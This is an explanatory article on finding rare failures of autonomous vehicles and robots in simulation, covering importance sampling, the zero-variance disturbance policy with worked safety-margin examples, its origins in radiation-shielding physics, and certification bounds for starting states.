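# Sampling rare failures in simulation with state-dependent disturbance policies

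## Why random simulation misses rare failures

Safety validation checks that an autonomous system, such as a self-driving truck or an aircraft collision avoidance system, operates safely in its intended environment. Real-world testing is dangerous and slow, so engineers do much of this work in simulation. They run the system many times, randomly varying the sensor errors and the behaviour of other road users, and count the failures. This soon exposes the faults of a system that fails often, but a reliable system may pass thousands of runs without failing, so its engineers learn neither how it fails nor how often.

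One remedy is to change the odds of the random events so that simulated runs fail far more often, then correct the results for this change. A disturbance policy is a rule that sets the new odds for the next random event at each step of a run, based on the state the simulation has reached.

### A truck and a noisy sensor

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planner of a commercial autonomous truck on a highway where another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane. The planner, the software that determines how the truck drives, is the system under test. The simulator supplies the road, the physics and the other vehicle. At every time step the scene has a state, s, which in the simplest description is the positions and speeds of both vehicles. The tester then sets a disturbance, x, which here is an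 error in the truck's perceived position of the nearest vehicle. The truck acts on the wrong position, and the simulator advances one step to a new state, s'. The whole sequence of states and disturbances is a trajectory, τ, and the failure set contains every trajectory in which the truck hits the other vehicle.

A tester free to choose any errors could make almost any vehicle crash. The disturbance model, p(x|s), keeps the test realistic by giving the probability of each disturbance x in state s during ordinary operation. Warner and colleagues used a bell curve centred on zero error, with a spread that grows with distance. Along the road, the standard deviation is 1 plus 0.02 times the gap to the other vehicle. Across the road, it is 0.2 plus 0.00625 times the sideways gap.

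Multiplying the probabilities of everything that happens in a run gives the probability of the run:

p(τ) = p(s₁) · p(x₁|s₁) · p(s₂|s₁,x₁) · p(x₂|s₂) · p(s₃|s₂,x₂) · …

The failure probability, μ, is the total of p(τ) over the failure set, or in other words the chance that a run under the disturbance model ends in failure. The failure distribution describes what runs look like given that they fail:

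f(τ) = 1{failure} p(τ) / μ

The symbol 1{failure} equals 1 for a run that fails and 0 otherwise, so f gives safe runs zero probability and scales up the probabilities of the failing runs until they add to one. This scaling keeps the relative probabilities of failures the same, so if one collision is twice as probable as another in ordinary operation, it is also twice as probable under f.

Warner and colleagues first ran simulations with noise drawn directly from the disturbance model. A simple textbook driver model crashed in 40.1% of these runs. The commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took just over 26 hours. If the collision probability μ were 0.0015, the chance of 2,000 runs without a collision would still be about 5% (0.9985 to the power 2,000), so the result is compatible with a collision in about one in 670 such cut-ins, as well as with one in a billion.

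### Four different aims

A tester's next step depends on what they want to know. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three tasks for methods that treat the system under test as a black box, using only its inputs and observed behavior. Falsification means finding any disturbances that cause a failure. Most-likely failure analysis means finding the failing trajectory with the highest probability under the disturbance model. The third task is to estimate the failure probability μ, which matters when a regulator or company must decide whether a system is safe enough to accept.

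A fourth aim is to sample failures in proportion to how often they would really occur, which means drawing trajectories from f. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) describes estimating f as a key step in validation and treats it as a Bayesian inference problem. The disturbance model serves as the prior over what happens in a run, and the run's failure is the evidence.

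The answers can differ greatly. Suppose the truck has two failure modes, or groups of failures that happen in the same way. In the first, small sideways errors persist for several seconds and the truck reacts late. A great many slightly different noise sequences cause this drift. Each is unlikely, but together they account for 9 runs in a million. In the second mode, one large error occurs at exactly the wrong moment. Few sequences cause this, and together they account for 1 run in a million, but the most likely one is more probable than any single sequence that causes the drift.

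Falsification returns the first failure it finds. A search for the most likely failure, such as adaptive stress testing, returns the sudden error, and fixing only that error would remove a tenth of the risk. Samples from f contain about nine drifts for every sudden error. Estimating μ gives 10⁻⁵ but doesn't describe either type of failure.

Samples from f alone also don't provide an estimate of μ. Ten thousand perfect draws would clearly show the nine-to-one split between the two modes, but they would show the same split if both modes were a thousand times rarer.

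### The price of waiting for failures

The simplest way to estimate μ is Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the system N times under the disturbance model and takes the share of runs that fail. Each run fails with a small probability μ, so its outcome, counted as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, has variance μ(1−μ). The average of N independent runs has variance μ(1−μ)/N.

An error of one in a million is trivial if μ is one in a hundred and ruinous if μ is one in ten million, so the useful measure is the error relative to μ. Dividing the standard deviation of the estimate by μ gives

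relative error = √((1−μ)/(μN))

Requiring this to be smaller than some target ε, squaring both sides and solving for N gives the form in which Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, state the requirement:

N > (1−μ)/(με²)

For a relative error of 10%, ε² is 0.01. If μ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives 0.99999/10⁻⁷, or almost ten million runs. If μ = 10⁻⁹, which Corso and colleagues consider realistic for safety-critical systems, it gives 10¹¹. In both cases the runs would contain about a hundred failures, because μN is close to 1/ε². The number of failures determines the precision, and the safe runs are needed only to obtain those failures.

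The truck simulations took 26 hours for 2,000 runs, or about 47 seconds per run. At that pace, ten million runs would take 15 years, and 10¹¹ would take 150,000 years. Using more machines would shorten the wait without lowering the total cost. At the $1.20 an hour that Warner and colleagues give for a cloud machine, ten million runs cost about $157,000 and 10¹¹ cost about $1.6 billion, for one scenario and one version of the software. A tester who only wants to see a single failure needs fewer runs, but still too many. With μ = 10⁻⁵, a 95% chance of at least one failure takes about 300,000 runs.

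### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws runs from some other distribution, the proposal q(τ), under which failures are more common. The share of these runs that fail is the sampled failure rate, and it is no estimate of μ, since the tester has tampered with the odds. The correction is to multiply each failure by its importance weight,

w(τ) = p(τ)/q(τ)

and to average over all N runs, with safe runs counting as zero:

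μ̂ = (1/N) Σ w(τᵢ) 1{τᵢ fails}

If a collision is a thousand times more probable under the proposal than in ordinary operation, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. To see why, write out its expected value under q:

Σ q(τ) · [p(τ)/q(τ)] · 1{failure} = Σ p(τ) · 1{failure} = μ

Any proposal q cancels out of the estimate's expected value, but only where it is not zero. The method's one firm condition is therefore that q(τ) must be positive for every failing trajectory that has positive probability under the disturbance model. If a proposal for the invented truck never generated the sudden error, the estimate would converge to 9 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁵. More runs would not fix this, and the results would look normal.

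Meeting the condition is not always enough in practice. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with two independent standard normal numbers, where the rare event is that the larger exceeds 6. This can happen in two equally probable ways, since either number can exceed 6. An adaptive method repeatedly shifted a bell-shaped proposal towards the rare events it had found. The proposal moved towards only one of the two ways, and the method estimated roughly half the true probability. A bell curve is positive everywhere, so the proposal did cover the second way, but with so little probability that it never appeared in the samples.

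Another of Owen's examples shows how a poorly chosen proposal affects the weights. A software project has ten tasks with random durations, and the goal is to estimate the probability that it takes more than 70 days. Plain simulation gave 2 overruns in 10,000 runs. Owen then made every task four times as long on average. This produced overruns, but one of the 10,000 runs had 43% of the total weight, and the whole sample was equivalent to about 5 equally weighted runs. Lengthening only the four tasks that hold up the whole project worked much better, but it required knowing which tasks those were. With 200,000 runs, it gave a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of about 1%, a variance some 1,200 times lower than plain simulation would have had with the same number of runs. The plain simulation's estimate of 2 in 10,000 was about six times as high.

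The best possible proposal is the failure distribution itself. When q = f, p(τ) cancels in the weight of a failing run, leaving w(τ) = μ. Every sampled run then fails and has a weight equal to the failure probability, so the estimate has zero variance and a single run is enough.

Testers cannot sample from f directly. Its denominator is μ, the quantity they are trying to estimate. Its numerator contains 1{failure}, and with a black-box system they have to simulate a trajectory to find out whether it fails. Practical methods therefore look for a proposal distribution close to f.

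### The trouble with long runs

A natural first attempt is to draw the full sequence of disturbances from a single proposal distribution before the simulation starts. This suits problems with a handful of random inputs, but a driving scenario of 200 steps with two position errors per step has 400. A normal distribution over 400 correlated inputs has 400 means and 80,200 variances and covariances, which the tester must fit from failures that are hard to find. Dropping the correlations removes most of these parameters, but the distribution then can't capture how an error at one moment makes a later error dangerous.

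*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) showed that, in a fairly general setting, importance sampling needs about exp(D) samples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal from the target. This divergence is the average, over draws from the target, of the logarithm of the ratio of target probability to proposal probability. Small increases in D therefore multiply the number of samples needed. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) applies the same threshold to rare events, where the target is f. Plain Monte Carlo is the special case q = p. The ratio f/p then equals 1/μ on every failing run, so exp(D) is exactly 1/μ, which matches the requirement above except for the precision factor.

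The divergence D for a whole run is the sum of the divergences at its steps. Suppose a proposal has a divergence of 0.1 at each step, which is a reasonable fit. Then exp(D) is about 3 over 10 steps, 22,000 over 100 steps, and 485 million over 200 steps. The last figure is far worse than plain simulation for a system that fails once in a hundred thousand runs. These figures indicate only the order of magnitude of the sample size. Owen notes that the theorem's guarantee, taken literally at 95% confidence, multiplies exp(D) by more than 10¹².

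A sequence fixed in advance also can't be adjusted to how the run is going. An error that would cause a collision while the other vehicle is alongside may have no effect if the truck has already braked and dropped back. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) illustrate this in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* with a pendulum that a controller tries to hold upright against random pushes. The pendulum can fall left or right, so a single bell curve over whole sequences of pushes, fitted to both kinds of fall, would centre on their average, which is hardly any push. A rule that uses the current angle to push the pendulum further the way it already leans produces both kinds of fall. Their method learned this rule and found falls on both sides, while 200 ordinary runs produced none.

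Such a rule is a distribution q(x|s) over the next disturbance given the current state, and the tester applies it afresh at every step. The thesis *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* proposed using a state-dependent distribution of this sort to approximate the distribution over failures. The object to fit now has the size of one step, however long the run. The weights stay simple too. The system under test and the simulator behave the same under both distributions, so, as Delecki and colleagues show, their probabilities cancel and only the disturbances remain:

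w(τ) = [p(x₁|s₁)/q(x₁|s₁)] · [p(x₂|s₂)/q(x₂|s₂)] · …

This is still a product over all the steps, so a poor rule still does worse on long runs, as a poor whole-run proposal does. But a good rule is much easier to find. An overview by the Stanford AI Lab links the approach to the Markov assumption, under which the next state depends only on the current state and the disturbance. When that holds and the state also includes whatever determines failure, choosing one step at a time need not reduce accuracy, because an exact rule exists. This rule, the zero-variance policy, reweights each disturbance in proportion to how likely it is to lead to failure.

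## The disturbance policy built from failure probabilities

To reweight a disturbance by how likely it is to lead to failure, a tester needs the per-state failure probability, v(s). This is the chance that a run in state s will eventually fail if all its later disturbances come from the disturbance model. For the truck, v(s) is tiny while the other vehicle is far ahead, larger when the two are close and the truck has misjudged the gap, and 1 once they have collided.

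Suppose for now that every run begins in the same state s₁ and that the disturbances are the only source of randomness, so that s and x together determine the next state s'. Suppose also that every run ends sooner or later, either in failure or in a safe end state, such as the cut-in being over and both vehicles driving on. Then v follows a recursion:

v(s) = 1 if s is a failure

v(s) = 0 if s is a safe end state

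v(s) = Σ p(x|s) v(s') for every other state, summing over all disturbances x

The last line separates the next step from the rest of the run. The run receives disturbance x with probability p(x|s), moves to s', and fails from there with probability v(s'). Multiplying these two probabilities and summing over all disturbances gives the probability of failing from s. For continuous disturbances, such as the truck's position errors, an integral replaces the sum. If the simulator stops every run after a fixed time, the state has to include the time remaining, because the same positions are less likely to lead to failure with one second left than with twenty.

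### The policy and its reading

The zero-variance policy multiplies the ordinary probability of each disturbance by the failure probability of the state it leads to, and divides by the failure probability of the current state:

π(x|s) = p(x|s) v(s') / v(s)

The ratio v(s')/v(s) is the factor by which the disturbance changes the chance of failure. A position error that raises this chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 is ten times as probable under the policy as in ordinary operation. An error that halves the chance is half as probable, and a disturbance that leads straight to a safe end state never occurs.

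The new probabilities add up to one in every state from which failure is possible. Summing π(x|s) over all disturbances gives Σ p(x|s)v(s') divided by v(s), and the numerator equals v(s) by the recursion.

The formula is also Bayes' rule. Suppose an engineer has a large archive of ordinary runs and picks out those that passed through state s and later failed. π(x|s) is the share of these runs in which the next disturbance was x. It equals the chance of x times the chance of failing after x, divided by the overall chance of failing from s. Because the policy accounts for how likely each disturbance is, it differs from an adversary that always applies the most dangerous one available. A violent error that almost never happens in ordinary runs stays rare under the policy unless other disturbances almost never lead to failure.

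The formula divides by zero in states where v(s) is zero. *Approximating zero-variance importance sampling in a reliability setting* (L'Ecuyer and Tuffin, 2008) leaves the ordinary probabilities unchanged in those states. This doesn't affect a run that starts where failure is possible, because the policy never enters a state where failure is impossible.

### Why its runs follow the failure distribution

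Take a run that starts in s₁, receives the disturbances x₁ to xₙ and ends in sₙ₊₁. Its probability under the policy is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

[p(x₁|s₁)v(s₂)/v(s₁)] · [p(x₂|s₂)v(s₃)/v(s₂)] · … · [p(xₙ|sₙ)v(sₙ₊₁)/v(sₙ)]

The term v(s₂) appears on top in the first bracket and underneath in the second, so it cancels. The same happens to every v up to v(sₙ). Only the first and last survive:

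p(x₁|s₁) · p(x₂|s₂) · … · p(xₙ|sₙ) · v(sₙ₊₁)/v(s₁) = p(τ) v(sₙ₊₁)/v(s₁)

If a run τ ends safely, v(sₙ₊₁) is 0, so the policy never produces it. If it ends in failure, v(sₙ₊₁) is 1, so the policy produces it with probability p(τ)/v(s₁). Since v(s₁) is the probability μ that a run from the starting state fails, this equals p(τ)/μ. These probabilities define the failure distribution f.

No other disturbance policy achieves this, because f determines the probability of each next disturbance at every state a failing run can reach. The same construction has a long history in the physics of particle simulation. In *Zero-Variance Monte Carlo Schemes Revisited*, Hoogenboom (2008) proved that a given estimator has only one zero-variance scheme, and found essential errors in some earlier authors' derivations.

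### One run would be enough

Dividing p(τ) by the probability that the policy gives to a failing run yields the importance weight:

w(τ) = p(τ) / [p(τ)/v(s₁)] = v(s₁) = μ

Every run has this same weight, as with any draws from f, however many steps it takes to crash. This gives the policy its name. A tester could simulate one run and multiply the ratios p(x|s)/π(x|s) along it to get μ exactly.

Sampling from f is still circular when done one step at a time. To choose the first disturbance, a tester needs v(s') for every possible next state, and applying the recursion once more to those values gives v(s₁), which is μ. *Variational approach to rare event simulation using least-squares regression* (2019) calls the result "somewhat useless" for this reason. Blanchet and Lam (2011), in *Rare Event Simulation Techniques*, likewise say that access to the exact distribution "defeats the point of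 using simulation" to estimate the probability, but they use it as the guide for building practical proposals.

A tester can use the policy as a guide by replacing v with a rough guess and rescaling the probabilities in each state to add up to one. The estimate stays unbiased if the guess is positive wherever failure is possible, and the better the guess, the less the weights vary from run to run. A tester who knows v exactly, perhaps from solving a small model, can still use the policy to generate as many examples of failure as needed.

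### A safety margin in four steps

An example small enough to solve by hand illustrates this. A vehicle's safety margin starts at 3. At each step, the disturbance reduces the margin by 1 with probability 0.1 or increases it by 1 with probability 0.9. The run ends in a collision if the margin reaches 0 and safely if it reaches 4.

The recursion gives one equation for each margin in between:

v(3) = 0.1 v(2) + 0.9 × 0

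v(2) = 0.1 v(1) + 0.9 v(3)

v(1) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 v(2)

The first equation gives v(2) = 10 v(3). Substituting this into the second gives v(1) = 91 v(3). The third then becomes 91 v(3) = 0.1 + 9 v(3), so v(3) = 0.1/82 = 1/820. About one run in 820 ends in a collision. With a common denominator, v(3), v(2) and v(1) are 8/6,560, 80/6,560 and 728/6,560.

The policy follows by multiplying. At margin 2, for instance, the probability of shrinking is 0.1 × v(1)/v(2) = 0.1 × 728/80 = 0.91.

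| Margin | Failure probability v | Chance of shrinking, ordinary | Chance of shrinking, policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8/6560 ≈ 0.0012 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 80/6560 ≈ 0.0122 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 728/6560 ≈ 0.111 | 0.1 | 0.901 |

At margin 3 the policy always shrinks the margin, because growth would end the run safely. At the other two margins it sometimes lets the margin grow, since some real collisions include a temporary recovery.

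The most direct collision takes the margin from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. In ordinary operation its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Under the policy it is 1 × 0.91 × 0.901 = 0.82. The weight is 0.001/0.82, or 1/820.

A collision can also include a detour, such as going from 3 to 2, back to 3, and then straight down. The ordinary probability of this run is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00009. Under the policy, the step from 2 back to 3 has probability 0.09, so the whole run has probability 1 × 0.09 × 1 × 0.91 × 0.901 = 0.0738. The weight is 0.00009/0.0738, again 1/820, because the detour makes the run about eleven times less probable under both distributions and so leaves their ratio unchanged.

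Adding up the probabilities of all the collisions gives the same μ. A detour is a return to margin 2 by way of either 1 or 3, and each detour multiplies the ordinary probability of the run by 0.09. Since each detour has two possible routes, the collisions with k detours have a total probability of 0.001 × 0.18ᵏ, and summing over all k gives 0.001/(1 − 0.18) = 1/820. Of these collisions, 82% are direct, about 15% have one detour and 3% have more. The policy produces runs in the same proportions.

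The same policy table applies wherever a run begins. Every run that starts from margin 2 still ends in a collision, and its weight is v(2), or 1/82.

For a relative error of 10%, plain Monte Carlo simulation needs 81,900 runs here. The zero-variance policy needs one.

### A fixed rule that does almost as well

A tester who doesn't know about v might swap the odds, shrinking the margin with probability 0.9 at every step regardless of the state. From margin 3, this rule produces a collision with probability 729/820, or about 88.9%. Each shrinking step has a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, and each growing step has a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9. Every collision from margin 3 has exactly three more shrinking steps than growing ones. The weights of the other steps cancel, so each collision has a weight of 1/9³ = 1/729.

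The estimate is right on average, since 729/820 × 1/729 = 1/820. It varies only with the share of runs that fail, and 13 runs are enough for a relative error of 10%. Because the failing runs have equal weights, they are exact draws from f. A tester who wants only examples of failure can use this rule and discard the one run in nine that ends safely. The remaining runs have the same distribution as runs from the zero-variance policy.

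The swapped odds are a case of exponential tilting, a standard way to build a proposal. It multiplies the probability of each disturbance x by exp(θx), for some θ, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If a shrinking step counts as x = +1 and a growing step as x = −1, setting exp(θ) = 9 turns the 0.1 into 0.9 and the 0.9 into 0.1, with no rescaling needed. The weight of a run then depends only on the sum of its disturbances. The fixed rule works so well in this example because that sum is the same for every collision.

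The zero-variance policy explains the choice of 9. If the safe end at margin 4 is removed, so that the margin can grow without limit, the chance of ever colliding from margin m is 1/9ᵐ, which satisfies the recursion because 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1. Each step down makes a collision nine times as likely, so the zero-variance policy for this altered problem shrinks the margin with probability 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 everywhere, exactly as the fixed rule does. Close to the collision, the zero-variance policy for the original problem is almost the same, with a probability of 0.901. The two policies differ most at margin 3, where one run in ten still escapes at once under the fixed rule.

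### Failures in two opposite directions

That luck does not carry over to a problem with two ways to fail. Suppose the vehicle starts in the centre of its lane with a barrier on each side. The first disturbance pushes it left or right with equal probability, which leaves a margin of 3 on that side. After that, each disturbance pushes it further out with probability 0.1 or back with probability 0.9, and the run ends safely if the vehicle returns to the centre. Each side is a copy of the previous example, so μ is still 1/820, with half the collisions on the left and half on the right.

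Under a fixed rule that pushes right with probability 0.9 at every step, about 80% of runs hit the right barrier, each with a weight of about 1/1,312. On the left side, a push to the right leads back towards safety, and its probability of 0.9 is the same as in ordinary operation. The rule therefore doesn't make a left collision more likely once a run is on that side, and it starts only a tenth of runs in that direction. One run in 8,200 ends in a left collision, with a weight of 5.

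A thousand runs have an 11% chance of including at least one left collision. Without one, the estimate is near 1/1,640, half the true value, and the results look very consistent. Owen's adaptive method also halved the estimate. With one left collision, the estimate is more than four times the true value. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 205,000 runs, two and a half times as many as plain Monte Carlo needs.

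Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, studied tilts that follow the most probable route to the rare event, as standard theory recommends. They proved that the variance grew as the event became rarer in some examples and was infinite in others. In all of these examples, the event could happen in more than one way. *Dynamic importance sampling for uniformly recurrent Markov chains* also addresses the poor performance of such fixed schemes, and replaces them with schemes that change the tilt during the simulation.

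Some fixed rules avoid this problem. If a rule pushes left or right with equal probability at every step, the vehicle hits a barrier in a quarter of the runs, and about 475 runs give a relative error of 10%. But many of the pushes cancel out, and each extra step between the centre and the barriers multiplies the number of runs needed by roughly 1.7. A rule that depends on the state needs fewer runs and takes hardly any more thought to design. If it leaves the probabilities of the first push unchanged and then pushes outward with probability 0.9 on whichever side the vehicle is, each side again behaves like the single margin, and 13 runs are enough for the same relative error.

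For problems too large to solve by hand, the same idea works with a rough formula for v. Blanchet and Lam give an example with two quantities that tend to drift downward, where the rare event is that either one climbs to a barrier. With a single barrier, the right tilt reverses that quantity's drift. With two, they approximate the chance of reaching each barrier from the current position with a simple exponential formula, and mix the two tilts in proportion to these chances. Early in a run, both tilts have a share of the weight, which then shifts to the tilt for whichever barrier the run approaches. The number of runs needed for a given relative error then stays bounded, however rare the event becomes.

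### From neutron shields to driving simulators

The zero-variance idea is much older than autonomous vehicles and comes from nuclear physics, where researchers wanted to know how much radiation would pass through a shield. *Rare event simulation in radiation transport* describes a difficulty with the same form as the truck's. Any one particle is very unlikely to get through a good shield, but a source emits so many that even a tiny fraction may be an unacceptable dose.

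Christensen (2004), in *Bibliography for Adjoints and Importance*, traces the first demonstration of a zero-variance estimator to Gerald Goertzel's June 1949 Oak Ridge National Laboratory report, *Quota Sampling and Importance Functions in Stochastic Solution of Particle Problems*. Goertzel showed that a single sample would be enough if the exact importance of a particle were known in every state. A particle's importance is its expected remaining contribution to the final measurement, so it corresponds to v(s). In a footnote that year, the physicist Herman Kahn wrote that he, Goertzel and two others had concluded in conversations at Oak Ridge that finding the best importance function was probably always equivalent to solving the adjoint problem. The adjoint problem is the transport equation worked backwards from the detector, just as the recursion for v works backwards from failure. Goertzel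 also suggested getting around the circularity by solving the forward and backward problems side by side and using each to improve the other.

Probability theorists reached the same formula from another direction. In the 1950s the mathematician Joseph Doob studied what happens to a Markov process when one conditions it on a future event. Let P(s,s') be the probability that a Markov chain moves from s to s', and let h be a non-negative function with h(s) = Σ P(s,s')h(s'). Doob's transform replaces P(s,s') with

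P(s,s') h(s') / h(s)

If h(s) is the probability that the event eventually happens from s, the transformed chain has the same distribution as the original chain conditioned on the event happening. When the event is failure, h is v and the transform is the zero-variance policy. The chain remains Markov even after this conditioning, so a tester who knows the current state can ignore the path that led there.

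Later work extended the formula from probabilities to costs. In L'Ecuyer and Tuffin's theorem, every transition may have a cost, and v(s) is the expected total cost from state s onward. The new probability of moving from s to s' is the original probability multiplied by the sum of that move's cost and v(s'), then divided by v(s). A failure probability is the special case where the move into failure costs 1 and every other move costs 0. *Zero-Variance Importance Sampling Estimators for Markov Process Expectations*, by Awad, Glynn and Rubinstein, showed that a zero-variance proposal that keeps the process Markov also exists for a wider class of quantities, including discounted rewards summed over an infinite horizon.

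L'Ecuyer and Tuffin then tested crude approximations of v on simulated machines built from several types of redundant components that break and get repaired. They estimated the probability that the system fails before everything is working again. In place of the true v, they used the probability of the most probable path to failure, or the sum over a few such paths. In the hardest case, with twelve components of each of three types, the failure probability was 3.9 × 10⁻²⁸. The approximation itself was eleven times too small, but simulating with a proposal built from it gave 3.9 × 10⁻²⁸. Balanced failure biasing, an established method that makes breakdowns more common without trying to imitate the zero-variance proposal, gave 1.8 × 10⁻⁴⁰. On a computer system that an earlier author had chosen to illustrate balanced failure biasing, the approximation gave a variance about 25,000 times lower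 than that method did. The approximation works best in systems like these, where a handful of paths accounts for most of the failure probability.

The same shortcut works for the safety margin. Counting only the direct path gives guesses for v of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 at margins 3, 2 and 1, all of them too low. After rescaling, the resulting policy shrinks the margin with probability 1, 0.917 and 0.917 at those margins, and every run still ends in a collision. The direct run has a weight of 0.00119, against a true μ of 0.00122, and runs with detours have slightly larger weights. A single run has a relative error of about 7%, so it estimates μ more precisely than 81,900 runs of plain simulation.

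Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) brought the result into safety validation in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*. They stated it as a policy over disturbances, proved it by the cancellation shown above, and tried it on a simulated car turning left across traffic. They were more interested in f itself, as a source of many different and realistic failures, than in the variance of an estimate. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) set out to learn the same policy, which they called the zero-variance environment policy, in order to estimate μ.

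The change from transitions to disturbances matters in practice. The older theorems let the analyst change the probability of moving from any state to any other, but a tester with a black-box planner can choose only the disturbance. The planner and the simulator then determine where the vehicles go next. The two versions agree when the state and the disturbance together determine the next state, because choosing a disturbance then amounts to choosing the next state. Corso and colleagues explicitly assume this in their derivation, where the disturbances account for all the randomness in a run.

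## Random starting conditions and randomness outside the policy's control

The derivation above assumed that every run begins in the same state and that the disturbances are the only source of randomness. Most tests break at least one of these assumptions. Driving scenarios begin with different gaps and speeds, and a simulator may randomly draw some values that the tester cannot set, such as another driver's reaction time.

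The same table of v works for every starting state from which failure is reachable, as Corso and colleagues pointed out in their work on the simulated left turn. If the table is exact and covers gaps of both 20 and 60 metres, an engineer can start the truck simulation at either gap and run the same policy to see how the truck fails. A policy learned from simulated runs may do worse in scenarios outside its training, and Warner and colleagues tested for this on shifted versions of their truck scenario.

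Producing a failure from each chosen start is not the same as reproducing failures as they would occur in operation, where the starts are random too. Let p(s₁) be the probability that an ordinary run begins in s₁. The failure probability is then

μ = Σ p(s₁) v(s₁)

and by Bayes' rule a share p(s₁)v(s₁)/μ of all failures begins in s₁. To sample from f, the tester has to draw the starts with these probabilities and then apply the zero-variance policy.

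### Three equally likely margins

Suppose the vehicle from the safety-margin example is equally likely to begin with a margin of 1, 2 or 3. Averaging the three failure probabilities gives μ = 816/19,680, or 0.0415.

| Starting margin | Share of ordinary runs | Failure probability v | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 0.111 | 89.2% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 0.0122 | 9.8% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 0.0012 | 1.0% |

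A tester who applies the exact policy but does not tilt the starts still gets a collision in every run, but a third of these collisions begin at margin 3, which is 34 times their true share. Each run's weight is now v(s₁), which ranges from 0.0012 to 0.111 depending on the start. The average of v² is 0.00416 and μ² is 0.00172, so the relative variance is about 1.42 per run. A relative error of 10% takes 142 runs, compared with about 2,310 for plain Monte Carlo and only one when the starts are also tilted.

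No improvement to the policy can reduce the 142. The variance of the estimate is the average variance among runs from the same start, plus the variance of v(s₁) across starts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) use this split for a related problem in reinforcement learning in *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design*, and note that the sampling policy cannot change the second term. The method of Delecki and colleagues draws its starts from the ordinary distribution, so it cannot reduce this term either. The term is small when all starts are about equally dangerous. If only one start in a thousand can lead to failure, and does so with probability 0.01, even the exact policy needs about 100,000 runs, because 999 of every 1,000 begin where failure is impossible.

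Once v is available, the tester can draw a tilted start by drawing from p(s₁), keeping the result with probability v(s₁) divided by the largest v, and otherwise drawing again. In the example this keeps 37% of the draws. Rejected starts take almost no computation, since the tester only looks up v and doesn't simulate them. If there are only a few possible starts, it is simpler to run the policy once from each and add up the weights, each multiplied by p(s₁).

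### Certifying a set of starting states

Sometimes the tester varies only the starting state. Engineers often use a simplified model to compute a set of starting states from which a controller should keep a system safe, and then want to know how often it fails to do so under a more accurate model. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) treat this as a problem of rare starting states in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. In their setting the starting state determines the outcome, so v is either 0 or 1 and the ideal proposal is the ordinary distribution restricted to the starting states that lead to failure.

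To approximate that region, they fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcome at untried points along with its own uncertainty. It directs most of the trial runs to the suspected border between safe and failing starts, and a few go to random places. They then wrap the predicted failing region in a polytope. With probability α they draw a start uniformly from the polytope, and otherwise they draw one from the ordinary distribution. If g is the uniform distribution, the proposal is

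q(s₁) = α g(s₁) + (1−α) p(s₁)

Since q is never smaller than (1−α)p, no importance weight can exceed 1/(1−α). Statisticians call this a defensive mixture.

The cap on the weights makes a guarantee possible for a finite number of runs. Let Z be the weight of a run that fails and 0 for a run that doesn't, with average Z̄ and sample variance V over N runs. Dietrich and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1−β,

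μ ≤ Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(N−1)(1−α))

This bound holds even if the polytope misses every failure, because the ordinary half of the mixture can still sample them. A poorly chosen polytope only makes V larger and the bound looser.

In their first test, a car had to brake behind another. They computed the candidate set for braking at 8 m/s² but simulated a car that brakes at only 3 m/s². The true failure rate, from 100 million plain runs, was 0.00845. The gap between their bound and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, while the gap for a standard binomial bound on plain simulation shrank in proportion to 1/√N. In the other test, a quadrotor with 12 state variables had to stay within a band of heights. With a million runs, α = 0.15 and β = 10⁻⁶, the new bound was 0.0138 and the binomial bound was 0.0143, compared with a true rate of about 0.0137.

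Both failure rates are around one in a hundred, and plain simulation already works well at that level. The formula looks less helpful for rarer failures. With the quadrotor settings, its last term alone is about 40/N, so certifying a rate of one in a million takes about 40 million runs, however good the proposal is. Plain simulation can support the same claim with 14 million runs if none of them fail. The bound includes the last term to allow for failures with the maximum weight that are missing from the sample.

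### A learned risk score for robots

A tester can also tilt scenarios without an estimate of v, using any score that tends to be higher where failures are more likely. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained a small neural network to predict whether a robot would fail in a given scenario. Despite its name, the criticality world model predicts only risk, not future states. The scenarios were bumps and hollows in front of a four-legged Go2 robot, pushes on a simulated arm, and different initial scenes for other robot arms.

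He and colleagues used the score mainly to choose training data. They drew high-scoring scenarios more often, trained a specialist policy on them, and added a gate that hands control to the specialist when the score passes a threshold. For comparison, they put the same kind of gate on a policy trained on randomly chosen scenarios.

| Test | Original policy | Random data and gate | Risk-guided data and gate |
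|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 walking (simulated) | 0.0358% | 0.0338% | 0.0147% |
| ManiSkill arm (simulated) | 5.84% | 3.27% | 2.08% |
| LIBERO arm (simulated) | 1.87% | 1.68% | 1.40% |
| RoboTwin two-armed robot (simulated) | 14.40% | 14.00% | 13.30% |
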